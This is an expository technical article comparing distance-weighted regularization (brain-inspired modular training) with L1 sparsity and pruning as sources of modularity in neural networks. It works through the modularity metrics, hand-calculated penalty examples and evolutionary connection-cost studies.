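# Do distance-weighted weight penalties add anything beyond L1 sparsity and pruning?

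## The two penalties and how modularity is measured

Distance-weighted regularization is a way of training artificial neural networks that gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes longer connections more heavily. The idea comes from brains, where a long nerve fibre takes up room, uses energy and delays the signal. When drawn, the resulting networks tend to show a few clusters of neurons, with short connections inside each cluster and few between them. This appeals to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes from its internal parts, because they can study a network that splits into pieces one piece at a time.

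But the penalty both removes connections and favors short ones over long ones. L1, an older and simpler penalty, removes connections without using positions. If a distance-weighted network looks modular, the distance weighting may be the cause, or the modules may be what remains of any network after most of its connections are removed. A comparison with L1 is needed to separate these explanations.

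### Weights, L1 and pruning

The simplest kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the answer, and the layers in between are called *hidden layers*. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are.

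A *regularization penalty* is a further cost, computed from the weights alone, that the person training the network adds to the loss. The uniform L1 penalty adds up absolute weights:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ |w|

The penalty strength λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting to save a unit of weight.

L1 drives weights to zero because its pull is as strong on a weight of 0.001 as on a weight of 5. L2, the common alternative, penalizes squared weights, so its pull fades as a weight shrinks, as Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) explain in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. Suppose the task alone would set a weight at 0.3, and the task loss rises by half the squared departure from that value. An L1 penalty of λ|w| with λ = 0.5 sets the weight to exactly zero, because the task's opposing pull there is only 0.3. An L2 penalty of ½λw² with the same λ shrinks it to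 0.2, where the two pulls balance. A weight that the task would set at 2 survives L1 but shrinks to 1.5. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) make the same distinction for any penalty on |w| raised to a power. They note that powers up to 1 can give exact zeros, while higher powers mostly just shrink the weights.

A weakness of L1 is that it penalizes total weight, not the number of connections, so two weights of 1 get the same penalty as one weight of 2. Soligo and colleagues therefore replace |w| with log(|w| + 1), which gives a penalty of 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight.

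In practice many weights never reach exactly zero, because training moves in finite steps and a weight that the penalty has shrunk jitters around zero. Magnitude pruning sets every weight whose absolute value is below some threshold to zero. Soligo and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of the largest absolute weight in the layer. They also remove hidden neurons whose total weight is below 1% of the layer's maximum, then continue training without the penalty so the remaining weights can recover from the shrinkage. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, prune gradually until 90% of the weights are gone. Pruning doesn't require a penalty beforehand, but L1 makes it much less destructive because it leaves many weights that hardly matter.

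### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced the best-known distance-weighted method for interpretability, brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT. It begins by laying the network out on a plane. Each layer occupies a row, with its neurons evenly spaced at horizontal positions x between 0 and 1, and successive rows lie a height y* apart. A connection then has length

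d = A |Δx| + y*

where Δx is the horizontal offset between its two ends and A sets the width of the layout. The preprint multiplies by A twice, once in the coordinates and once in the distance. In the journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark count it once, as here.

The training then charges each weight for its length:

total loss = task loss + λ (Σ d |w| + Σ y* |b|)

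The second sum covers the biases b, which don't connect two neurons and are weighted by the constant y*. If A is 0, every connection has the same length y*, so the whole penalty is uniform L1 with strength λy*. A positive A adds to this L1 penalty λA|Δx| times the absolute value of each connection's weight.

For their experiments on fitting formulas, Liu and colleagues chose A = 2 and y* = 0.1. The penalty per unit of weight is then 0.1λ for a vertical connection and about 2.1λ, or 21 times as much, for one that runs the full width of the layout. In the earlier example, the weight would be 0.3 under the task loss alone. With λ = 0.5, it shrinks to 0.25 if the connection is vertical and to zero if the connection runs the full width, although it is equally useful in both cases.

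Gradient descent (the small-step training described above) copes badly with this charge on its own. Suppose a neuron has learned something useful at the wrong end of its row. Shortening its connections would mean unlearning the function and rebuilding it somewhere else, and the loss would rise on the way. So BIMT adds *neuron swapping*. Every S training steps (200 in these experiments), the algorithm gives each neuron an importance score, the sum of its absolute incoming and outgoing weights:

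s = Σ |w_in| + Σ |w_out|

The algorithm takes the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer, with k = 6 for the formula networks and 30 for several others. For each one, it calculates how Σ d|w| would change if that neuron swapped places with each other neuron in the layer. It then makes the swap that reduces the sum most, or none if no swap reduces it. Both neurons keep all their weights, so the network still computes the same function. Scoring saves time, since trying every possible ordering is infeasible. Because the algorithm works layer by layer, it can't fix an arrangement that needs coordinated swaps in several layers, a limitation that Liu, Gan and Tegmark acknowledge in the journal version.

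Liu and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks lack the modules found in brains because they have a *permutation symmetry* that brains lack. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their weights, changes neither the task loss nor the usual penalties, whereas reordering the neurons of a brain changes the amount of wiring it needs.

The symmetry explains why an L1 network has no orderly layout. It is much less clear that it explains a lack of modules, since neurons can form a tightly connected group wherever they are. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes linear networks with one hidden layer that learn to copy their input to their output. A penalty built from a product of L1 and L2 norms, which ignores neuron positions, led to modular connections. Plain L1 gave sparse connections without modules, and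 L2 gave dense ones. So a penalty can produce modules without breaking the symmetry, at least on a toy task, but this is no evidence that plain L1 will.

### The ablation grid

An ablation removes one component of a method to see what it contributed. BIMT has two components besides L1. Switching each on or off gives four networks, and a network with no penalty is the fifth.

| Training | Charge per unit of weight | Swapping | Role of positions |
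|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | No | None |
| L1 | Same for every weight | No | None |
| L1 + distance | Grows with length | No | Change which weights survive |
| L1 + swapping | Same for every weight | Yes | Change the layout only |
| L1 + distance + swapping (BIMT) | Grows with length | Yes | Change both |

Liu and colleagues used this grid in the original work, and Nainani (2024) used it again in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Soligo and colleagues also removed distance and swapping separately.

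In the "L1 + swapping" row, exchanging two neurons does not change the L1 penalty, so the algorithm chooses swaps using a distance-weighted penalty that is not applied to the weights in training. The result is essentially an L1 network with its neurons rearranged. Swapping can change the connections only when training also uses the distance-weighted penalty, because moving a neuron changes how strongly its weights are penalized from then on.

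Some studies omit parts of the full grid. The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* reports modularity scores only for no penalty, L1 and BIMT. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) compares the same three for recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another. A gap between L1 and BIMT in those studies could come from the distance penalty alone or from the penalty together with the swaps. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024) uses a different grid. It starts from L1 and multiplies each weight's penalty by distance, by communicability (a measure of how readily signals spread between two neurons along all possible routes), or by both.

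These comparisons all depend on the strength of each penalty. Two neurons at random positions in adjacent rows are on average a third of the width apart, so with A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the average rate is about 0.77λ. Setting A to 0 and changing nothing else cuts it to 0.1λ, a nearly eightfold reduction. The L1 network would then keep more weights and look less modular for reasons unrelated to geometry. A *matched comparison* adjusts λ until the networks have the same accuracy, sparsity or average penalty.

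### Structural and functional modularity

A network is *structurally* modular to the degree that its weights connect neurons within groups rather than across them. It is *functionally* modular to the degree that groups of neurons or weights serve separate tasks or respond together. The two need not coincide. *Growing Brains* (Liu et al.) points out that neurons may cluster by activity mainly because of correlations in the input, and that these clusters can vanish when the input changes.

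To measure modularity, researchers turn the network into a graph. Filan and colleagues make each neuron a node and each connection an undirected link of strength |w|. This discards the biases and the signs of the weights. An example small enough to check by hand has inputs a and b, hidden neurons g and h, and outputs p and q. Four weights of size 1 form two chains, a–g–p and b–h–q, and two weights of size 0.5 connect the chains, one from a to h and one from b to g. The natural grouping puts each chain in its own group.

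**Newman's Q** compares the weight inside groups with what chance would put there. A good division is one with fewer links between groups than expected, as Newman argues in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, and merely having few is not enough. Newman and Girvan's definition in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* amounts to

Q = Σ (e − a²)

with one term per group. Here e is the fraction of all weight that lies inside the group, and a is the fraction of all link ends, counted by strength, that belong to it. In the example the total weight is 5, each group contains 2 and each owns half the link ends, so Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.30. Prune the two crossing weights and Q rises to 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.50.

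That 0.50 is the maximum Q for two groups. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity*, k equal and fully separate modules score 1 − 1/k, so ten of them score 0.9. A low Q may therefore reflect a small number of modules rather than poor separation between them.

Sparsity is a worse problem. Reported values of Q come from a search for the best-scoring grouping, and in a sparse graph the search nearly always finds one that scores well. *Modularity and random graphs* (2025) puts the best Q between 0.667 and 0.790 for large random graphs in which every node has exactly three links. Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman (2023), in *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs*, prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the best Q of a graph with an average of d links per node is at least of order 1/√d. Keeping a quarter of the links therefore doubles this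 lower bound. These theorems concern links of equal strength, but there is little reason to expect pruned networks to be different. Any penalty that removes weights can raise Q without organizing the network into modules. In the journal version, Liu, Gan and Tegmark themselves call for a "careful disentanglement of network sparsity and modularity".

Q also fits layered networks badly because its chance baseline lets any neuron connect to any other, whereas a perceptron connects only adjacent layers. Soligo and colleagues found that the Louvain algorithm, a fast and popular method of searching for the grouping with the highest Q, splits modules that run the depth of a network into shorter pieces. Such splits can raise Q. For example, two separate chains of five equal weights score 0.50 when each chain is one group, but 0.55 when each is divided into two groups at its middle link.

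**Module isolation** is Soligo and colleagues' simpler alternative. For one module it is

I = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

where W_int is the absolute weight inside the module and W_ext the absolute weight between it and the rest. The network's score is the average over modules, or zero if there is only one. Each chain in the example has 2 inside and 1 crossing its border, so isolation is 0.67, and pruning the crossing weights takes it to 1. Isolation has no correction for chance. If links fell evenly at random, two equal halves would still score about 0.33, and twelve equal groups about 0.04, so scores mean little without the number of modules.

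**Normalized cut**, or n-cut, runs the other way, and lower is more modular. It takes the weight that crosses each group's border, divides it by the group's volume (the sum of its neurons' link strengths), and adds up the results:

n-cut = Σ W_ext / vol

A group's volume counts each link inside the group twice, once at each end. In the example each volume is 5, so n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4, and it drops to 0 after pruning. Filan and colleagues use twelve groups in their main experiments. With that many groups, evenly spread random links would give an n-cut of about 11. Their untrained perceptrons have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

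To control for sparsity, they also randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, 50 times for a perceptron, and compare the trained network's n-cut with those of the shuffled copies. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the trained network, and so the same sparsity. A network with a lower n-cut than its copies has *relative* clusterability, which sparsity alone cannot produce. This is the most reliable structural score here for comparing networks that keep different numbers of weights.

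**The adjusted Rand index**, or ARI, links structure to function. Soligo and colleagues compute it from two groupings of the same neurons. One comes from the weights. For the other, they record every neuron's activity while the network runs, correlate each pair of neurons, and look for groups in the graph of correlations. The index then goes through all pairs of neurons and counts those that share a group in both groupings, with a correction for luck:

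ARI = (N − E) / (½(N₁ + N₂) − E)

N is the number of pairs placed together in both groupings, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers placed together in each grouping, and E is the number expected by chance, N₁N₂ divided by the number of all pairs. (The formula that Soligo and colleagues print has a denominator of zero when the groupings are identical, presumably a misprint.) Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Suppose the activity-based grouping of the six example neurons matches the chains except that it puts output p with b, h and q. Then N = 4, N₁ = 6, N₂ = 7 and E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, so moving one neuron in a network this small lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.32.

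Shi and colleagues define function differently. They silence one weight at a time and measure how much the output for each task changes, to test whether a set of weights is used for one task or several.

Q, isolation, n-cut and ARI depend only on weights, activities and group labels, so moving the neurons does not change them. It does change *coordinate-dependent* measures, such as total wiring length. *Growing Brains* uses two others: the fraction of neurons with no member of their own functional cluster among their eight neighbours on the grid, and the average spatial size of the clusters. The L1 penalty ignores neuron positions, so an L1 network should do no better on these measures than a random layout of itself, and a worse score than BIMT's is not evidence about its connections.

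A drawing of the network is also coordinate-dependent, and it hides small weights. Liu and colleagues draw every connection with a thickness proportional to its weight relative to the largest in the layer. The thinnest lines are invisible, so those connections look as if they had been pruned.

### What geometry might add

The strongest possibility is that distance weighting produces a different network, whose connections divide into groups more cleanly than L1 and pruning can achieve. A matched comparison would have to show this difference in a score that ignores coordinates.

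Distances might instead only make the network easier to read when drawn, with fewer crossing lines but connections no more modular than those of an L1 network. That is useful, but it doesn't require a distance penalty during training, because anyone can train with L1, prune, and then rearrange the neurons.

Geometry might instead select among equivalent arrangements. A hidden layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings that all compute the same function with the same L1 penalty, and a distance-weighted penalty favours a few of them. That choice matters on a chip with physical wires, even though Q, isolation, n-cut and ARI are the same for every ordering.

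## A worked example of what coordinates can and cannot change

Much of the difference between a uniform penalty and a distance-weighted one can be worked out from their formulas without training a network. The arithmetic below does not appear in any of the papers; it applies their formulas to small invented networks. Every surviving weight has size 1, so the results show which connection patterns each formula penalizes lightly. The patterns that training produces also depend on the task.

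### Reordering the neurons

Uniform L1 gives all n! orderings of a hidden layer of n neurons the same penalty. Random starting weights do not favour any position, and gradient descent applies the same rule to every neuron, so every ordering of the finished network is equally likely. An L1 network should therefore score at chance on coordinate-dependent measures. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, its connections should have an average length of about 0.77, whether they form ten clean modules or none.

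Work on ordinary networks supports the view that the order of neurons is mostly arbitrary labeling. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that a single reordering can align two networks throughout their training, so that blending their weights at each stage raises the error only a little. The same reordering also transfers a pruning pattern. When the connections that repeated magnitude pruning had kept in one network were reordered and applied to the other, the second network trained from that sparse starting point to the accuracy of the original dense network.

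Even a distance-weighted penalty does not determine a unique layout. A layout and its mirror image have the same penalty, and so do all left-to-right orders of equal-sized modules with no connections between them.

Some networks have less symmetry. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, the layers read from and write to one shared set of neurons, which must keep the same order everywhere. Its attention heads (units that fetch information from other positions in the text) work independently, so neurons can be swapped within a head, and whole heads can be swapped with each other, but single neurons can't be swapped between heads. Liu and colleagues restrict their swaps accordingly. For images, they also fix the input pixels, whose positions already have meaning.

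Under uniform L1, the swapping could wait until training ends. Swapping neurons only reorders the gradient, so with plain gradient descent and exact arithmetic, runs with and without swaps would produce the same network at every step, except for the neurons' positions.

Real training departs from the exact equivalence in two ways. The first is the optimizer. Liu and colleagues train with Adam, which sets the size of each weight's steps using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. If the code exchanges the weights but not these averages, each moved weight takes steps sized for a different weight. The papers describe exchanging the weights and do not mention the averages. The next round of swaps comes 200 steps later, and at Adam's default settings about 82% of the squared average would still date from before the previous swap. The mismatch could therefore change the result,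 but nothing about it favours modules.

The other is chance. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different answers, and these differences can grow. On modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59), Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights. The final network differed noticeably from the original between the second layer and the output, although its modules mostly stayed in the same positions. A single L1 network and a single L1 + swapping network may therefore differ by chance alone, and only averages over many random starts can show an effect of swapping.

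This suggests that a fairer test of readability would rearrange the L1 network's neurons before drawing it. After training with uniform L1, pruning, and freezing the weights, we would swap the positions of neurons until no swap shortens the wiring. The search can consider every neuron, not just the highest-scoring ones, because it runs only once. We would run the same search on the finished BIMT network so that both networks get the same help.

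If the BIMT network still has shorter wiring per unit of weight, and the search found a good layout for each network, then the connections themselves must be different. The length of the best possible layout doesn't depend on where the neurons started, so it measures the pattern of connections. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) use a related idea in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, judging a network's wiring cost against the lowest and highest possible.

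### A separate threshold for each connection

Statisticians call regression with an L1 penalty the *lasso*, and a version with a different penalty rate for each weight a *weighted lasso*. Distance weighting applies the same kind of penalty to neural networks. After training converges, a weight can stay at zero only if the gradient of the task loss with respect to that weight is no larger in magnitude than λd, so the threshold depends on the connection's length.

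In the experiments on fitting formulas, Liu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, with λ at 0.01 for the middle 10,000 and at 0.001 before and after. At the higher value, the threshold is 0.001 for a vertical connection and 0.021 for one across the full width. The ratio between these thresholds depends only on A/y*, because multiplying every length by a constant has the same effect as multiplying λ. For modular addition they chose y* = 0.5 and kept A = 2, so the penalty rate for the longest connections was 5 times that for the shortest, compared with 21 times for the formulas.

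If a task doesn't need a connection between two would-be modules, any positive penalty should remove it. In one of Liu and colleagues' formula tasks, one output depends only on inputs 2 and 4 and the other only on inputs 1 and 3, and BIMT finds two separate modules. This is a weak test of geometry, since uniform L1 should also remove useless connections. An L1 network might still get stuck with hidden neurons that mix the two halves, but whether it does can't be determined from the formulas.

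Geometry matters more for connections that are slightly useful. Suppose the task loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.01 that pushes a crossing weight away from zero, and a uniform penalty has a threshold of 0.0077, the average of the distance-weighted thresholds at λ = 0.01. The uniform penalty keeps the weight, but the distance-weighted penalty removes it if the connection spans more than about 45% of the width. When two connections could do the same job, the distance-weighted penalty also favors the shorter one.

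Pruning can widen the difference. The penalty shrinks a surviving long weight more than an equally useful short one, so a magnitude threshold is more likely to remove the long weight. Further training without the penalty does not restore it.

Continuing to reduce the penalty on short connections does not improve every kind of modularity. Soligo and colleagues subtract a constant from each connection's length before applying the penalty. Lengths in their networks run from 1 to about 1.41, so subtracting 1 removes the penalty on vertical connections. Networks trained this way kept many vertical weights and had well-isolated modules, but those modules matched groups of neurons with correlated activity poorly, with an ARI that never exceeded 0.3. Soligo and colleagues settled on a constant of 0.95, which leaves a small penalty on vertical connections.

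### Splitting one block into two

A block of connections between two adjacent rows of 32 neurons, again with A = 2 and y* = 0.1, shows how far geometry can favour modules. Moving one place along a row adds 2/32 = 0.0625 to a connection's length. Eight neighbouring neurons in the upper row each connect to all eight directly below them, which makes 64 connections. Splitting the block down the middle into two 4-by-4 blocks removes the 32 connections between them.

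For an m-by-m block with its neurons side by side, the sideways distances add up to (m³ − m)/3 places. That is 168 places for the large block and 20 for each small one. The distance costs are therefore

one 8-by-8 block: 168 × 0.0625 + 64 × 0.1 = 16.9

two 4-by-4 blocks: 40 × 0.0625 + 32 × 0.1 = 5.7

The table also lists the uniform penalty and the average distance penalty when the same neurons are placed at random within their rows. All figures are before multiplying by λ.

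| Connections | Uniform cost | Distance cost, random places | Distance cost, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-by-8 block | 64 | 49.0 | 16.9 |
| Two 4-by-4 blocks | 32 | 24.5 | 5.7 |
| Cost after splitting, as a share of the original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Splitting the block halves the uniform penalty and cuts the distance-weighted penalty by about two thirds, so distance weighting adds an incentive to split. Under distance weighting, the crossing connections that splitting deletes have an average penalty of 0.35, and the remaining connections average 0.18. A uniform penalty rescaled to give the same total for the original block would be 0.26 per connection. Compared with that, distance weighting raises the average penalty on crossing connections by about a third and lowers it on the rest by about a third.

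The extra incentive disappears when the neurons are placed at random, because crossing connections are then as short, on average, as any others. So the distance term and swapping might achieve more together than separately. Swapping matters particularly in Soligo and colleagues' training, which applies the penalty only after the network has learned useful computations. They suggest that relocating neurons can then shorten the most valuable connections, which reduces the penalty on them.

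The table also shows that wiring length can be misleading. The two small blocks have a wiring length of 24.5 when placed at random and 5.7 when placed side by side, a more than fourfold difference for the same network.

The incentive to split shrinks when y* is larger or the layer is wider. With y* = 0.5, splitting reduces the penalty from 42.5 to 18.5, or 0.44 of its original value. In rows of 100 neurons, with y* back at 0.1, the fraction is 0.41. Neighbours are closer together in a wide row, so the distances within a small block add little to its penalty. Geometry therefore mainly affects groups that take up much of the row.

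Short connections don't have to form modules, however. In the split block, a connection between the two neurons on either side of the border has a penalty of 0.16, less than the 0.29 for one between opposite corners of the same small block, because the penalty depends only on length.

In a larger example, each of the 32 neurons in a row has four connections to the row below. These connections can form eight separate 4-by-4 blocks, or each neuron can connect to the four nearest below it, so that neighbours share partners and the network has no natural borders. Both patterns have a uniform cost of 128. The blocks have a distance cost of 22.8 and the overlapping pattern costs about 21.1, or 8% less. If both networks are divided into the same eight groups, Q is 0.88 for the blocks and 0.66 for the overlapping pattern. A distance penalty therefore favours local connections, but whether those form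 separate modules depends on what the task needs. The overlapping pattern also shows that Q can be high for a network with no gaps anywhere.

The two penalties differ most for neurons with many connections. A neuron's first connection can run straight down, but each additional one has to run sideways as well. Soligo and colleagues give this as their intuition for why distance weighting concentrates a computation in few weights. The distance-weighted penalty is 0.43 for a neuron connected to the three nearest neurons in the next row, and 2.15 for one connected to the nearest nine. Tripling the number of connections therefore multiplies this penalty by five, whereas it multiplies a uniform L1 penalty by three.

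Distance weighting can reverse which of two networks has the lower penalty. Suppose an input feeds a hidden neuron directly above it, which feeds nine neurons in the next row. The uniform L1 penalty is 10. Replacing the hidden neuron with three copies, each feeding three of the nine, raises the penalty to 12 because the input now needs three connections. With distance weighting, the penalty is 2.25 for the single neuron but only 1.95 for three copies spaced three places apart. Both networks compute the same function, but the one with copies forms more separate groups. Rearranging the neurons in the first network would not produce the second, so coordinates can change the connections themselves here.

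It is unclear whether trained networks copy neurons this way. In one of Liu and colleagues' formula tasks, the three outputs are sums of the squares of one, two and three inputs. BIMT computed each square once, in a single neuron that the outputs shared. The formulas in the worked example predict this, because copying a neuron with three or fewer partners does not reduce the penalty. Their modular addition networks contained many copies of one small pattern, in which three neurons feed one. This is consistent with copying, but Liu and colleagues do not compare these networks with an L1 network.

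### Equal λ, unequal penalties

These differences are moderate, and setting A to 0 at the same λ also weakens the penalty, which can easily outweigh them. It cuts the average rate nearly eightfold in the formula experiments, but only from 1.17λ to 0.5λ where y* = 0.5. If the experiments followed the preprint's formula literally and multiplied by A twice, the averages with distance would be 1.43λ in the formula experiments and 1.83λ where y* = 0.5, and dropping distance would weaken the penalty about 14-fold and nearly fourfold, respectively.

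The simplest remedy is to rescale λ. To match a distance-weighted penalty with λ = 0.01 in the formula experiments, the L1 network needs a λ of about 0.0077, not 0.001. In Soligo and colleagues' formula, the average length after subtracting 0.95 is about 0.13, so replacing it with 1 without changing λ would make the penalty nearly eight times as strong for small weights. They used λ values ten times lower for the networks without distance weighting.

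Mészáros and colleagues instead divide every distance by the average distance, which keeps the average rate at λ. They need this because their neurons move during training, and the penalty would otherwise grow or shrink with the size of the layout. In the formula networks, this would give a rate of 0.13λ for a vertical connection and 2.7λ for one across the full width.

Both remedies equalize the average penalty over all possible connections, but a distance-weighted network keeps short ones. After division by the average distance, the penalty on the two 4-by-4 blocks totals 7.4λ, compared with 32λ under uniform L1 at the same λ. A comparison that was fair at the start of training therefore penalizes the distance-weighted network too little by the end, so no single correction to λ is right for the whole of training. The weaker penalty may let that network keep more weights, which could improve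 its accuracy but make it look less modular.

It is safer to train each method at many values of λ and compare the whole curves of accuracy against sparsity, because the methods' λ values then don't have to correspond. Researchers can compare networks with the same accuracy and number of surviving weights to see whether the distance-weighted ones are more modular. If one method's curve is higher throughout, that method is also more accurate for the same number of weights.

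Such curves would also address a question Liu and colleagues left open. When a journal referee objected that BIMT reduces performance, they replied that BIMT encourages both sparsity and modularity, so it was unclear which caused the loss. Comparing networks of equal sparsity would separate the two effects.

The curve has to come from varying λ, though. Liu and colleagues plot a related curve for a small regression problem by training one network per method and gradually raising the pruning threshold. Their curve shows how well each trained network tolerates pruning, but if the L1 network was trained with too weak a penalty, it is at a disadvantage at every point.

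The full comparison takes little compute at this scale. Five training methods, six penalty strengths and five random starts make 150 runs. Each example usually takes minutes on a single processor, and hours at most, according to the notes with KindXiaoming's public code for the method, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*.

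## Evolved networks charged for their connections

The comparison between penalizing the length of connections and penalizing their number predates BIMT by ten years. It comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers want to know why brains and gene networks are modular. In 1899 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested that modules might be a side effect of reducing wiring. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this idea by evolving small neural networks on a computer, with and without a penalty on connections.

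### The retina task

The main task has eight inputs, which represent the pixels of a retina. Certain patterns on the left four pixels count as an object, as do certain patterns on the right four. The network has to answer whether both halves contain an object. An obvious solution is to judge each half separately and then combine the two answers, but the scoring doesn't require this, because it measures only the share of the 256 possible inputs that the network answers correctly.

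The networks have three hidden layers with at most 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Each connection is either absent or has a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2. Each run keeps a population of 1,000 networks, which start out random. In each generation, the better networks tend to leave more copies. Mutation gives each copy a 20% chance of gaining a connection, a 20% chance of losing one, and smaller chances of changes to individual weights and biases. Clune and colleagues ran each treatment 50 times for 25,000 generations and analyzed the best network from each run.

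One treatment selected for performance alone, and the other for performance and low connection cost. The algorithm never adds the two together, so it has no λ. A network beats another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. To give performance priority, cost counted in only 25% of comparisons, although results were similar when it always counted. Only the ranking of costs matters, so multiplying every cost by a constant changes nothing, which avoids the problem of unequal penalties at equal λ.

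Each network is penalized by the sum of the squared lengths of its connections. The inputs sit in a row, one unit apart, and the output also has a fixed position. Before calculating this sum, the program moves the hidden neurons to the positions that minimize it, so a network never gets a high penalty merely because its hidden neurons are badly placed. Because the lengths are squared, the program can find these positions exactly, by putting each hidden neuron at the average horizontal position of the neurons it connects to. BIMT's neuron swapping only approximates such a search.

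The table gives these results and those of a third treatment, which penalized the number of connections. The second column of results shows how often the left and right inputs fell into different modules when the network was divided in two to maximize Q. The last column shows how often the network contained one neuron that solved the left half of the problem perfectly and another that solved the right half perfectly.

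| Selection for | Median Q | Left and right inputs separated | A neuron for each half's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | 0.18 | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Performance and short connections | 0.42 | 56% | 39% |
| Performance and few connections | 0.36 | 52% | 10% |

The median network evolved with the length penalty got 100% right, compared with 98% for the median network evolved for performance alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections are easier to optimize.

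They also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance at almost every combination, including many with high connection costs and low modularity, so selection for performance alone should not favour modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, lower cost went with higher modularity.

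### Counting connections instead of measuring them

A penalty on the number of connections, like L1, does not depend on node positions, though it differs from L1 in penalizing a weight of 2 the same as a weight of 1. The published article reports that adding this penalty produced significantly higher performance and modularity than selecting for performance alone. The figures in the table come from the supplement to the preprint, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), *The evolutionary origins of modularity*.

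The cost on the number of connections, which uses no coordinates, raised Q three quarters as much as the length cost did and separated the left and right inputs almost as often. The difference in Q between the two costs was not significant (p = 0.15), but length may still add something. The 95% confidence interval for the median Q under the length cost runs from 0.25 to 0.45, and 50 runs could easily miss a modest difference.

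The length cost did produce single neurons that solved half the problem more often, in 39% of runs against 10%. The supplement's p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁹ looks far too small for 50 runs per treatment. Fisher's exact test on the rounded percentages gives about 0.002, still good evidence of a difference. This result is the best sign in the study that length contributes something. It fits Soligo and colleagues' intuition that distance weighting concentrates a computation, although here it is concentrated in neurons rather than weights.

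The length cost also had an advantage that a general-purpose penalty would lack, because the order of the inputs matched the structure of the task. Suppose two hidden neurons each read four inputs. If one reads the left half and the other the right half, the squared horizontal distances add up to 10. If one reads the odd-numbered inputs and the other the even-numbered ones, they add up to 40. Both arrangements have eight connections, so a cost on the number of connections would be the same for both. The length cost favours the grouping the task needs, before performance is considered.

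Clune and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the inputs mattered by shuffling their positions at the start of each run. The median Q was 0.35 and the median performance was still perfect, and neither differed significantly from the result with ordered inputs. So the rise in Q did not depend on a helpful arrangement of the inputs.

Two other controls are less informative about geometry. In one, the second objective was a random number instead of a cost, and modularity did not rise, so adding a second objective is not enough by itself to produce modules. In the other, mutations removed connections up to ten times as often as they added them, and the networks did not become modular. According to the published article, however, the biased mutations did not reduce the number of connections either, so this control did not test whether sparsity produces modules.

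The press materials for *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* attribute modularity to "fewer and shorter" connections. The experiments support "fewer" much better than "shorter".

### Random networks that do nothing

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, asked whether connection costs also produce hierarchy, meaning modules built out of smaller modules. They kept the earlier definition of cost and wrote it as

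cost = Σ A d²

where A is 1 if two neurons are connected and 0 if they are not, and d is the distance between them after the hidden neurons have moved to their best positions. The size of a weight makes no difference.

The main task is a logic problem whose eight inputs are grouped into pairs, then pairs of pairs. In 30 runs per treatment, networks evolved with a penalty on connections were more modular and more hierarchical than networks evolved for performance alone. They also solved more of the intermediate problems, though final performance was similar.

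The more revealing experiment used random networks instead of evolved ones. A network of this shape needs at least 11 connections to link every input to the output, and has room for 58. For each number from 11 to 58, Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks in which every input had a path to the output, or 960,000 in all, without testing whether they could perform any task. Networks with few connections still tended to be modular and hierarchical, while those with many tended to be neither. All the networks that had evolved under a penalty on connections fell in the sparse, modular region.

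This makes the effect of a connection cost much easier to explain. Selecting for low connection cost moves the population into a region where modular networks are common, whatever the task. Clune and colleagues had found the same relationship between cost and modularity in a smaller check on random networks.

The survey does not show whether the number of connections or their length is responsible, though, because it plots modularity against total squared length, which generally rises with every added connection. The same data could separate the two if networks with the same number of connections were compared. If, for example, the 20,000 networks with 25 connections were no more modular when their wiring was shorter, length would have no effect of its own in this survey.

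### Whether sparsity is enough

Sparsity alone is nearly sufficient to produce high modularity as measured by raw Q, partly because Q is biased towards sparse graphs. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks*, raises this objection to Clune and colleagues' explanation. Random networks of ten nodes had an average Q of 0.278 with 20 connections and 0.135 with 50. Espinosa-Soto then compared each network with random rewirings that kept the number of connections at every node, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. On this normalized score, both groups averaged about zero. High Q in sparse random networks is therefore not evidence that they are more modular than expected from their sparsity.

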